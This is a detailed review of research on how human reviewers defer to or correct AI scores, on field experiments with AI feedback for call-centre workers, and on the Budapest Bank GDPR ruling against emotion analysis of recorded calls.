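The experiment closest to the situation of a manager who sees an AI score took place in Greek schools. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The 5 was wrong, and teachers could easily see this from a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to see either four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which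 deserved a 2. They also told teachers, again at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5.

| Deserved mark | Who supposedly gave the 5 | Average distance between the teacher's mark and the deserved one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Colleague | 1.38 |
| 8 | AI | 1.58 |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.93 |
| 2 | AI | 1.81 |

A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points off. When the mark was too low, about half of the error remained after review by a professional who had the answers. Teachers left slightly more of the error uncorrected when they thought an AI had given the mark. The difference was 0.20 points, or 0.30 after adjusting for differences between the teachers, which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% larger gap. When the mark was too high, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

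Only the label was randomly assigned, so its effect is the experiment's most secure finding. But that effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. The experiment can't show how much of that error came from seeing the 5 at all, because every teacher saw a 5. Some may have thought the work deserved a 7. Teachers also commented that they consider things like illness and learning difficulties when they grade. That might explain why they left a generous mark unchanged, but it is unlikely to explain why they left a harsh one.

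The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but no clear effect on older, less qualified or less confident teachers. These groups' results overlap enough that the differences may be due to chance. Still, they give employers no reason to assume that the supervisors most confident with technology will make the best reviewers.

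The team suggests that teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague because strictness makes an AI seem competent. This explanation is tentative because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh, and they gave these ratings after they had graded the work.

### Biased advice about job applicants

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct an AI that favoured one race. The researchers recruited 528 Americans online and gave them up to four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the choices of anyone who wasn't paying attention. A careful participant therefore had to pick two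 people from one group and one from the other.

Each participant first chose without any advice, then chose for three more jobs with recommendations from a simulated AI. For well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer, the estimated chance of picking a white majority was:

| AI's recommendations | Chance of picking a white majority |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white applicant | 49% |
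| White applicants about 74% of the time | 75% |
| White applicants only | 90% |
| Non-white applicants about 74% of the time | 25% |
| Non-white applicants only | 9% |

Participants who were even-handed at the start reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate, and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. Participants who called the recommendations poor also followed them. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly white applicants when the AI recommended only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs.

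This result doesn't show that people ignore visible mistakes, because the applicants were about equally good and any choice among the four was defensible. A participant in a hurry could reasonably use the AI to break the tie, and the unfairness appeared only in the pattern of choices. Call reviewers face a similar problem when software gives slightly lower empathy marks to workers with a certain accent, because each mark may look reasonable by itself.

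Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues got a rather different result in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, which tested professionals with money at stake. In the summer of 2023 the team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the team could pay the professionals more for choosing well.

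One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The team told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

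This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants were averse to algorithms rather than too trusting of them. But the discrimination affected the professionals' choices anyway, because they rejected good and bad advice alike. So even if reviewers often disagree with the software, an employer can't infer that they are catching its errors.

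### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring can mislead even a careful reviewer. A manager who listens to a whole call may give it 65 after seeing an AI score of 50, when he would otherwise have given it 80. A manager who approves the 50 without listening to the call shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Requiring managers to listen to calls would prevent the second error but not the anchoring.

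Anchoring depends partly on when people see the number. In a study in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor either before or after some background information, then made a numerical estimate. On average, those who saw the anchor first moved 51% of the way from it to the true value, while those who saw it after the background moved 68%. If Ana deserved 80 and the anchor was 50, the same adjustments would give her about 65 if the reviewer saw the anchor first and about 70 if they saw it later, both still below what she deserved.

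*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which participants shifted their judgements towards an AI's estimates, and shifted them further when they were short of time. Call-centre managers are often short of time too, and although they can approve an AI's score in seconds, checking it may take seven minutes.

Even a little extra work can also discourage reviewers from correcting AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. When participants had to supply the correct figure for each error they reported, they reported fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Managers will probably also accept more wrong marks if call-scoring software requires a written justification for changing a mark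 but lets them accept one with a click. The employer could ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither.

A reviewer may also lack the information to disagree, as Ana's manager does if he reads only the garbled transcript. He may even feel surer of the mark because he and the AI seem to have reached it separately. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's prediction and their own information as independent, though they weren't. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. On average, its predictions didn't improve their performance, but extra information about the patient did. For Ana's manager, the equivalent information would be the recording, or the billing record that shows whether the customer got his refund.

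Finally, a reviewer may see an error but not feel free to correct it. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the hiring and lending professionals, who put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A call-centre manager will learn not to change marks if their boss sees every change as favouritism.

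Pressure to disagree with the AI doesn't necessarily help reviewers correct its errors. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. They relied on the advice less when a human resources evaluator could see how much they had used it. If Calder Broadband praised managers for disagreeing with the software, it would get more disagreement, some of it wrong. It should instead judge managers by whether their final marks are correct, which requires someone else to grade a sample of the same calls.

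### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The obvious way to avoid anchoring is to hide the AI's mark. One experiment provides some evidence on how much seeing it changes a manager's ratings. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players worked in ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined the worker's pay. The manager was either a skilled player working alone, a skilled player who also saw an AI's rating, or an AI.

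| Who rated the worker | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Person who saw the AI's rating | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI alone | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |

The ratings of managers who saw the AI's view were about a third of the way from the other managers' ratings to the AI's. The difference in average pay between the two groups of managers could have been due to chance. There was also no correct rating to compare with, so we can't tell whether the AI's advice made the managers less accurate or just less generous.

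Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used a task with a clear right answer. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of made-up tissue samples. People do this well alone, but the AI repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first of three experiments, participants who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who learned that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same. In the third, a general warning about errors also helped, but people with the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without it. For an easy judgement, such as whether Ana gave her name, a manager may do best without an AI suggestion.

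In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after its advice had stopped. A manager who has approved the software's empathy marks for a year may likewise have adopted its standard for empathy, and could give similar marks even when grading blind. It would be safer to check the software against blind grades from someone who doesn't normally see its marks.

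If reviewers never see the AI's view, they also lose whatever it gets right. A compromise is for the reviewer to record a judgement first, then see the AI's view and decide whether to change anything. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, tested this at a Ghanaian charity that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Each of 697 applicants had written six short essays, which evaluators graded from 1 to 5 against fixed criteria, much as a manager fills in a scorecard. Applicants with at least 18 points could go on to an interview. Each applicant's result came from one of three sources, chosen at random: a person, OpenAI's GPT-4, or a person who graded each essay, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one.

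Recording a grade first kept the evaluators independent. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed more than 80% of the time, though some of these evaluators had moved part of the way towards GPT-4's grade. But the charity hired no more of these applicants than of those whom people had graded alone, and the advice made grading slightly slower. When GPT-4 alone decided who qualified for an interview, the charity hired about 26% of applicants rather than 15%.

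GPT-4 also gave higher grades on average, so more of its applicants probably reached the fixed threshold of 18, which may account for part of that gain. But the interviewers didn't know who or what had graded the essays, so they had no reason to favour the AI's choices. The result casts doubt on the idea that independent reviewers will improve on an AI. Reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's score can't be influenced by it, but this helps only if their own judgement is good.

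Reviewers who judge first might also get stuck on their own first mark. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) tested for this in a randomised trial. Reviewers scored a research paper under conditions that made it look worse, and could then revise their scores. Their revised scores were about the same as those of reviewers who had not given the lower scores first. People can evidently change their minds when they have a good reason, but they may not see a grade from an AI as a good reason if it comes without an explanation.

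Software could also point out a disagreement without giving its own mark. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) suggests using GPT models as a "second grader" that flags inconsistent grades for another look. In a call centre, the manager would fill in the scorecard, and the software would then prompt him to recheck, for example, question three. This gives him no number to anchor on if the question is marked 0–10, but on a yes/no question it reveals the AI's answer, as does a list containing only flagged calls.

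### How far this carries over to calls

None of these experiments involved call-centre managers. Reviewing calls should be easier than reviewing job applicants in one respect, because managers can check the answers to many scorecard questions in the recording, whereas nobody can look up which of two equally qualified applicants deserves an interview. The hiring results are therefore a better guide to questions about empathy or tone. The Greek teachers and the people who checked emissions figures are a closer match for factual questions, and they still let errors through.

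The teachers had an easier job than a manager does, because they had one exercise to mark and a list of the correct answers. A manager has to find the relevant moment in a recording, possibly for dozens of calls in a row. But a manager also knows the worker and may have to justify a low mark in person, which should make managers more careful. It could also make them more generous to workers they like. The hiring and lending professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI's advice as without it.

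Reviewing many AI scores could make managers rely on them either more or less. The Ghanaian evaluators relied on GPT-4 less as they graded more essays, apparently because they noticed that it didn't mark down essays written with AI. A manager who checks 50 scores and finds them all correct, however, may stop checking.

The biggest difference is that nobody in these experiments could hear from the person they were judging. A worker who can see her marks can, for example, tell her manager to play the first ten seconds of the call. This gives him information that the AI lacked, and he can check it quickly. Appeals may therefore catch a much larger share of the errors they cover than routine reviews do.

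No published experiment seems to compare reviewers who see the score, reviewers who see only a flag, and reviewers who see neither. A call centre could run one, with its managers' agreement, by planting errors. It would take calls that two careful graders had already marked, change some of the marks, and mix these calls into the managers' normal reviews. Some managers would see the false marks, some would see only which question to check, and the rest would grade blind. About 95 planted errors per group would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% if each error went to a different manager. Because each manager would review several, the experiment would need somewhat more. The call centre should also count how many correct marks each group wrongly changes, and remove the planted marks before they reach anyone's record.

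## Field experiments with AI feedback for customer service staff

Many employers say they use AI scoring to coach workers. Researchers have run several field experiments, which study real staff in their normal jobs, to test whether AI feedback improves customer service workers' performance. It usually did, but the gain depended on who delivered the feedback, how much there was and whether workers looked at it.

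### A dashboard that staff could ignore

The most recent experiment involved support staff at an American software company. Hisham Abdulhalim and four colleagues published it online in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in September 2026. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the design. The team built a model that predicts how a customer would rate a call from its transcript and features such as interruptions and call length. One group of workers got the company's usual coaching. A second group could also open a dashboard of their own predicted ratings, updated daily. A third group had the same dashboard with their team's average added.

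Offering the dashboard had a limited effect overall. Workers who chose to look at it improved, but less so if it also showed the team average. Nordqvist doesn't report how many workers there were, how the company assigned them to groups or how large any effect was, so it is unclear whether the improvement was large enough to matter.

The limited overall effect is compatible with the improvement among workers who looked at the dashboard, since feedback can't help those who don't read it. But workers who look at a dashboard may be keener than those who don't, and might have improved anyway. Suppose 100 workers get the dashboard and 30 use it. The predicted ratings of those 30 rise by 5 points and the other 70 stay the same, so the average rises by 1.5 points. If the 30 would have improved by 3 points without the dashboard, it added only 2 points for each of them, and a simple comparison of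 users with non-users would make its effect on users look 2.5 times as large as it was.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by assigning workers to the groups at random. The group with the usual coaching then also contains about 30% keen workers, who improve by 3 points and raise that group's average by 0.9. The difference between the groups is 1.5 − 0.9, or 0.6 points. If an unopened dashboard affects nobody, all of that difference must come from the 30% who used the dashboard, so the effect on each user is 0.6 / 0.3, or the correct 2 points. Nordqvist doesn't say whether Abdulhalim's team made this adjustment, and warns that the workers who looked at the dashboard may have differed from the rest.

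Even a correct estimate of the dashboard's effect on workers who chose to use it wouldn't show what would happen if the company made it compulsory. The workers who didn't use it may have had the most to learn, or they may have known that daily scores would only worry them.

Another weakness is that performance was measured by the model's own predicted rating. Suppose the model has learned that customers give low ratings to calls with many interruptions. If interruptions annoy customers, a worker who interrupts less will please them more. But if angry customers are harder to talk to without interrupting, she could raise her predicted rating without making anyone happier. Real customer ratings would settle this, but customers rate few calls, and those with strong feelings are the most likely to respond.

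### Comparing workers with their team

Nordqvist gives no reason why showing workers the team average reduced the gain. Workers above the average may have relaxed, and those below it may have become discouraged. A comparison can also hide progress. If everyone on Ana's team improves by 5 points, the average rises by 5 and she is as far below it as before. A chart of her own results would show her improvement.

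Part of the difference could also come from which workers used each version of the dashboard. If the team average discouraged workers with low scores from looking, those who used that version would have had less room to improve than those who used the other.

The experiment tested a fairly mild comparison, since a worker who sees the team average doesn't learn who came top or bottom. Dialpad's leaderboard and the wallboards in Christl's review reveal more. We can't assume a public ranking would have the same effect, and one with a bonus attached might make people work harder. But if the purpose is coaching, the result gives employers a reason to leave out comparisons, which costs them nothing.

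### The source of the feedback and what workers believe about it

An earlier experiment separated the quality of AI feedback from workers' feelings about it. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied 265 new recruits at a large Asian financial company, which they call Omega. Each recruit made 100 calls a day for a month to borrowers who were more than 15 days late with loan repayments. The phone system chose the borrowers at random.

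Every day each recruit got an email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. The company randomly decided whether an AI or an experienced manager produced this feedback. It also randomly decided which of the two to name as the source, so about half of the recruits were told the wrong one. The amounts below are in local currency, and the recruits had collected about 9,500 a day (around $1,360) in the month before.

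| Who produced the feedback | Who the recruit thought produced it | Recruits | Average collected per day | Rise from the month before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 | 19.3% |
| AI | Manager | 69 | 11,882 | 24.2% |
| Manager | AI | 66 | 9,994 | 4.0% |
| Manager | Manager | 66 | 10,489 | 9.5% |

Recruits who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's feedback. Recruits who believed their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. An employer that is honest about the source of feedback is limited to the first and last rows of the table, where the AI's advantage is 6.9%, about half of what the company gained when it presented AI feedback as a manager's.

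The AI reviewed five calls per recruit per day, the same number as the managers. The gain therefore did not come from the AI's ability to check every call, which is the main selling point of the scoring systems. An employer could apparently get much of the coaching benefit while leaving 95% of a worker's calls unexamined.

The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers', and offered more suggestions for each. Tong and colleagues treat this as a sign of quality. A system that invented mistakes would also score well on that measure, but the extra money suggests that most of the advice was sound, and in a pilot the AI was wrong about fewer than 1% of the mistakes it identified. Each manager reviewed about 110 calls a day, which in an eight-hour day leaves just over four minutes to review each call and write the feedback. The experiment shows that the AI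 did better than hurried managers, and managers with a lighter load might have found more mistakes.

In a later survey, recruits who thought their feedback came from an AI trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them. Tong and colleagues describe these reactions as psychological bias, since the AI's feedback was better and Omega was using it to help staff rather than replace them. That description is unfair, at least for the worry about jobs. Tong and colleagues themselves cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI systems to replace people, and they call workers' concern about this valid.

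The content of the feedback affected trust much more than the label did. AI-produced feedback raised recruits' trust in its quality by 4.7 points on the survey's scale, whatever they had been told about its source. Being told that the feedback came from an AI lowered trust by 0.8 points. So workers may come to trust an AI coach if its advice works, though a one-month experiment can't show whether the effect of the label would fade.

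An employer that hides the AI to avoid the label's large effect will struggle to persuade workers that later scores are fair if they discover the lie. The experiment didn't measure how workers react to such a discovery. The employer could instead have a manager check the AI's findings and present them openly as a joint effort. Tong and colleagues suggest that managers pass on AI feedback, but none of their four groups was told that a manager was doing this.

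### Feedback delivered by a person

*Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on phone sales staff. Two of the researchers also worked on the Omega experiment. In the first of the three experiments, 429 workers got coaching from either an AI or a manager. The AI's advantage was greatest for workers in the middle of the company's performance ranking and small for those at the top and bottom.

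The team's own summary, *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020), attributes this to different causes. The weakest workers got more feedback than they could absorb, while the strongest were the most averse to being coached by an AI. The second experiment therefore gave some of 100 low-ranked workers a version of the AI coach that offered less feedback, and their performance improved substantially. A software designer can thus fix overload without involving a manager.

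The third experiment randomly assigned 451 top- and bottom-ranked workers to an AI coach, a human coach, or a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Both groups did best with the combination of AI and manager, and the bottom-ranked workers gained more from it than the top-ranked. The summary doesn't give the size of these gains, so they can't be compared with Omega's 6.9%.

This third experiment is a good argument for having a person deliver AI feedback, but it provides little evidence that human review would catch the AI's mistakes. According to the summary, the managers' role was to communicate the AI's feedback, and the benefit came from their interpersonal skills. A manager who explains a suggestion kindly may well make it more useful without checking whether it is right.

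In a later European study, trainers had more discretion. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) followed 147 call-centre workers at a large asset manager through most of 2023. Each worker had a one-to-one training session about every two weeks. The trainer, a former call-centre worker, used to prepare by choosing three calls and writing a report on them. In interviews, both trainers and workers complained that the chosen calls were unrepresentative, and the two sides sometimes argued about the calls.

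The company then gave trainers an AI tool that labelled all of a worker's calls by topic and communication technique and measured how long the worker spoke, stayed silent or put the customer on hold. Trainers decided what to pass on, and workers had no direct access to the data. If a worker was slow with questions about unemployment, for example, the trainer could find those calls and discuss what made them difficult. This use of the tool is closer to call recommendation than anything the AI Coach Assist team tried on workers, although the trainers could also see performance data.

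The average call became about 60 seconds (9%) shorter. Calls shortened by 131 seconds (17%) for workers with less than about four months in the job and by 41 seconds (7%) for the others. New workers put customers on hold for less time, which suggests that they had learned answers they used to look up. Longer-serving workers used fewer filler words and phrases such as "I think". Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, but only 7% of calls received a rating and the rise was of borderline statistical significance. Still, there is no sign that workers saved time by rushing customers.

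The company introduced the tool team by team rather than randomly assigning individuals. Two of its five teams got it in May and two more in July, and the researchers compared them with the teams still waiting and with very experienced colleagues. Call times in the groups had followed similar trends before the rollout, and comparing only the May teams with the July teams before the July teams had the tool gave similar results. But each team had its own trainer, so one outstanding trainer could have influenced the result. The paper's margins of error account for differences between workers but not between teams, and with only five teams the real uncertainty is probably larger.

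This study also avoids the self-selection in the 2026 dashboard experiment. Training was compulsory for all but the most experienced workers, so both keen and reluctant workers got feedback based on the AI's data. Workers have to choose to check a dashboard each day, whereas a trainer gives them feedback in a scheduled meeting.

Tong and colleagues suggest that companies consider AI feedback for established staff and managers' feedback for newcomers, because in the Omega experiment the AI label seemed to do harm only among recruits with less than about four months' service. The evidence for this advice is limited, since the experiment covered 265 people who had all been there for seven months or less, and each comparison included only a quarter of them. At the European company, newcomers gained the most from AI data once a trainer had chosen what was worth discussing, so keeping AI away from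 new staff altogether could deny it to those it would help most.

### Penalties, stress and pay

Good results from AI feedback don't show that the same AI is fit to grade people. Suppose it highlights 24 mistakes in a worker's calls and is wrong about three of them, roughly the error rate of the best models in the 2026 test by Laskar and colleagues. This is useful for coaching, because she can ignore the three and learn from the other 21. But if she lost a mark for each highlighted mistake, she would lose three marks unfairly, however accurate the other 21 were.

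At Omega, the managers who gave feedback had no say in promotions or dismissals, which the human resources department decided, and company policy forbade staff to share their results with one another. The recruits therefore had less to fear from the AI than workers whose scores affect their bonuses. Nobody left during the month, and the experiment couldn't have detected a wrongful warning or dismissal caused by the AI's mistakes.

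Neither Tong and colleagues nor Fouarge and colleagues compare results by accent, so their averages could conceal workers whom the software often misheard.

The two papers don't report effects on stress or pay either, and the accounts of the other experiments mention none. The omission of stress is serious because earlier research linked it to monitoring that includes feedback. A worker can collect more money or finish calls faster and still dread the daily email. Workers interviewed at the European company welcomed the AI's charts of their progress when trainers showed them, which is mildly reassuring, but people can like a chart and still find constant monitoring stressful.

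The European workers took an average of about 196 calls a month, so saving a minute on each would free more than three hours a month, which the company could use for emails and administrative work. The company had long aimed to keep the average call below 600 seconds. The workers who got the new training had averaged 636 seconds beforehand, so a fall of 60 seconds would bring them to 576, within the target. If the company then lowered the target to 550, they would miss it again, despite having learned to do the job better.

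## Budapest Bank: a ruling on AI that ranked calls for staff

The field experiments tested whether AI feedback works. A Hungarian regulator considered whether an employer may lawfully analyse every call to produce that feedback. In the case, Budapest Bank's software ranked calls and people decided what to do about them. On 8 February 2022 the regulator fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in its recorded calls.

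### What the bank did

The regulator, Hungary's National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH), learned of the software during another case. It opened an investigation in 2021 because the bank hadn't clearly told customers about the analysis. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

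The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published NAIH's short account of the case as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to that account, the bank recorded all customer service calls, and each night the software analysed the new recordings. It searched for keywords, estimated the customer's emotional state and sorted customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Designated employees then marked customers for customer service to call back. The system kept the results and the recordings for 45 days.

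The authority's annual report, NAIH (2022), adds that senior employees made this choice and that the bank also used the results to rate its customer service staff. The bank aimed to control quality, prevent complaints, keep customers from leaving and make staff more efficient.

The list therefore served mainly to find unhappy customers, whereas AI Coach Assist finds calls for coaching. But both systems analyse calls in bulk, after which a person decides what to do next, and the bank's analysis could also affect workers. It is unclear whether the software assessed workers' emotions too, since the annual report refers to the emotional state of "the speaker" and the shorter account to that of the client.

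### Why the analysis was unlawful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, such as consent. The bank relied on legitimate interests, which covers a use that is necessary for the organisation's own aims, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh those aims. The bank's stated aims were to retain customers and improve its internal efficiency.

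To use this basis, an organisation has to weigh its aims against the effects on people. The bank's written assessment established only that the analysis was necessary for the bank's aims. The bank didn't properly examine whether the analysis was proportionate or how it would affect customers. In a separate impact assessment, the bank concluded that the risk was high because the software could profile or score people and the results could have legal consequences for them. Neither document contained measures that would really have reduced the risk.

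The authority also objected that the bank had blurred two very different aims, calling customers back and rating staff. Suppose the software flags a call between Ana and an angry customer. Calling him back takes a few minutes of his time and may solve his problem. If the bank also uses the result to rate Ana, she may lose part of a bonus. The callback may be easy to justify, but that doesn't justify the rating, which affects a different person in a different way.

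Customers couldn't have learned much about this from the bank's privacy statement. It mentioned quality control and complaint prevention but left out customer retention and staff efficiency, and it contained nothing of substance about voice analysis. A customer who read it might have expected a supervisor to listen to the occasional call, but was unlikely to have guessed that software assessed her mood on every call.

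Neither official account describes what the bank had told its employees. However, the authority ordered it to limit its use of their data to what was necessary and to give them proper information, including an accurate account of the consequences, which suggests that the bank had told them too little. The consequences are probably the most important part of such a notice for a worker. If she reads only "We analyse calls for quality", she won't know whether an angry customer can lower her rating.

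People also have a right to object when an organisation uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. The bank's system had no technical means of respecting an objection. NAIH pointed out that the right is meaningless if people can exercise it only after the analysis, particularly when the analysis is brief or happens only once. A customer who rang Budapest Bank in the afternoon had only until that night to find out about the software and object before it analysed the call. A bank would need to offer the choice before or during the call, for example by letting customers press a key, and the software would have to skip the recordings of customers who objected.

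A worker's objection is harder to handle, because she is on all of her calls. If the software skipped every call she took, the bank could miss unhappy customers who hadn't objected. It could instead leave her out of the staff ratings while still using her calls to find customers. This is another reason to separate the two aims. (The right to object isn't absolute, since an organisation can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests.)

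These faults went beyond paperwork. The bank claimed in both its privacy statement and its assessment that it fully respected people's rights, but its statements to the authority confirmed that it had known for years that it provided neither adequate information nor a right to object. It had decided that it couldn't solve the problem and carried on.

The authority concluded that the bank had no legal basis for automatically analysing its recordings, either for keywords or for emotion, because the balancing exercise was invalid. It also found that the bank had broken the rules on limiting data to stated purposes, informing people, respecting objections and building privacy into a system's design.

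It added that only free and informed consent could have provided a legal basis, and that the bank had never given customers the chance to consent. An employer would struggle to rely on its workers' consent, since people who depend on it for their wages may not feel free to refuse.

### Emotion inferred from voice

DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022), a commentary by two Hungarian lawyers on the full decision, reports that the authority pointed out how poorly the software predicted customers' emotions. The commentary also says the authority believed AI should assess people's emotional state only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

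Neither the commentary nor the official accounts give an error rate, so the case doesn't show how often the software was wrong. The authority said more generally that the results of such systems are hard to confirm and may be biased. This concern is reasonable, because speech-emotion software typically works from features such as pitch, loudness and pace, and a customer may speak loudly because he is angry, hard of hearing or on a bad line. Accuracy may also depend on the speaker's sex, as it did with the much newer audio models in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*.

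The call-backs gave the bank a partial check on the ranking, because an employee who rang a customer could find out whether he was unhappy. But the bank could not find unhappy customers this way if the software had ranked them near the bottom. It could also have had staff ring some customers chosen at random, without telling staff which customers those were. If half of each group turned out to be unhappy, the ranking would be no better than chance at finding unhappy customers.

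The workers had less protection from errors than the customers did. If the software mistook a loud customer for an angry one, the bank called him unnecessarily and learned of the mistake when he said he was happy. The worker's rating would improve only if somebody reported the mistake and corrected the record, and neither official account mentions this step.

Even a perfect emotion detector would be a poor way to rate workers, because a customer's anger may have nothing to do with the worker who takes the call. Suppose Ana handles disputed bills, and 30% of her customers are already angry when she picks up. Her colleague takes new orders, and only 5% of his customers are angry at the start. If both handle their calls equally well and never change a customer's mood, the software will correctly detect anger six times as often on her calls as on his.

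DLA Piper advises companies to test such software on non-personal data first and to use personal data only after those tests succeed. It also advises them to keep monitoring the software's performance and its effects on people, and to stop and recalibrate it if the results are poor. This is sensible advice, but even an accurate system would need a legal basis.

### How much the human decision counted

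The authority described the employees' role when it set out the facts, but it did not, in either official account, treat that role as a safeguard or a reason to reduce the fine. Every breach it found either arose before an employee looked at the list or was unrelated to the employee's decision.

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 calls a day and its staff choose 40 customers to call back. The software has also analysed the voices of the other 1,960 callers without their knowledge, and most of them get nothing in return. Careful staff might prevent a bad decision about who gets a call, but they can't inform people in advance or supply a legal basis for an analysis that has already happened.

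The authority didn't list Article 22, the GDPR's rule on significant decisions made solely by automated means, among the bank's breaches. Lewis Silkin's description of the fine as partly for automated decision-making is therefore misleading. The most likely explanation for the omission is that people chose whom to call, though neither account gives the authority's reason.

It is also unknown how often the senior employees departed from the software's order. Kovács (2023), a thesis by a Hungarian lawyer, argues that a decision is in effect fully automated when a supervisor accepts a machine's proposal without reservation. On that view, the bank might have faced the extra charge if its employees had simply called the first 40 names.

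In an Italian case from the year before, nobody reviewed the ranking. Foodinho, a food delivery company with about 19,000 riders, scored each rider automatically and gave those with higher scores first choice of delivery slots. Kovács reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million in July 2021, partly because it hadn't given riders adequate information or ensured that they could ask for human intervention and contest decisions. Adding human review would have dealt with only part of the case against Foodinho. Budapest Bank had people making the choice and still broke the rules on information.

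### What a different system could avoid

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Liber and Bereczki (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, write that the authority found emotion analysis of every incoming call disproportionate to the risks. *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, stresses that the authority didn't find the use of AI unlawful in itself, and attributes the result to the bank's inadequate assessments. A company might be able to make the same analysis lawful by describing it better if the second reading is right, but not if the first is.

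The orders suggest that each reading is right about part of the system. The authority told the bank to stop analysing emotions altogether and didn't let it try again with a better assessment. It allowed the rest of the analysis to continue if the bank made it comply with the GDPR. So a keyword search with proper notice, a working right to object and a sound balancing exercise might well be lawful.

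Suppose Calder Broadband wants to call back customers who are about to leave. It could search transcripts for phrases such as "cancel my contract" and ignore the sound of the voice. A recorded message could explain the search before the call begins and let customers opt out. Calder could delete the results after a week and keep them out of workers' ratings. If it later wanted to use them for coaching, it would assess that use separately and tell workers first.

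This design avoids most of what went wrong at Budapest Bank, but Calder would still be analysing personal data from thousands of calls to find a few dozen customers, and would have to show that this was necessary. Kovács explains that an organisation must justify why it can't achieve its aim by less intrusive means. One obvious alternative is to ask customers to press a key at the end of a call if they are unhappy. Calder could reasonably argue that few people would respond, as Fouarge and colleagues found at the asset manager, but it should test this before buying the software.

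Switching from voice to text might not solve the emotion problem either. When a language model labels a customer "furious" from a transcript, the label is still a guess about his emotional state, based on his words instead of his voice. By contrast, anyone can confirm that a customer said he wanted to cancel.

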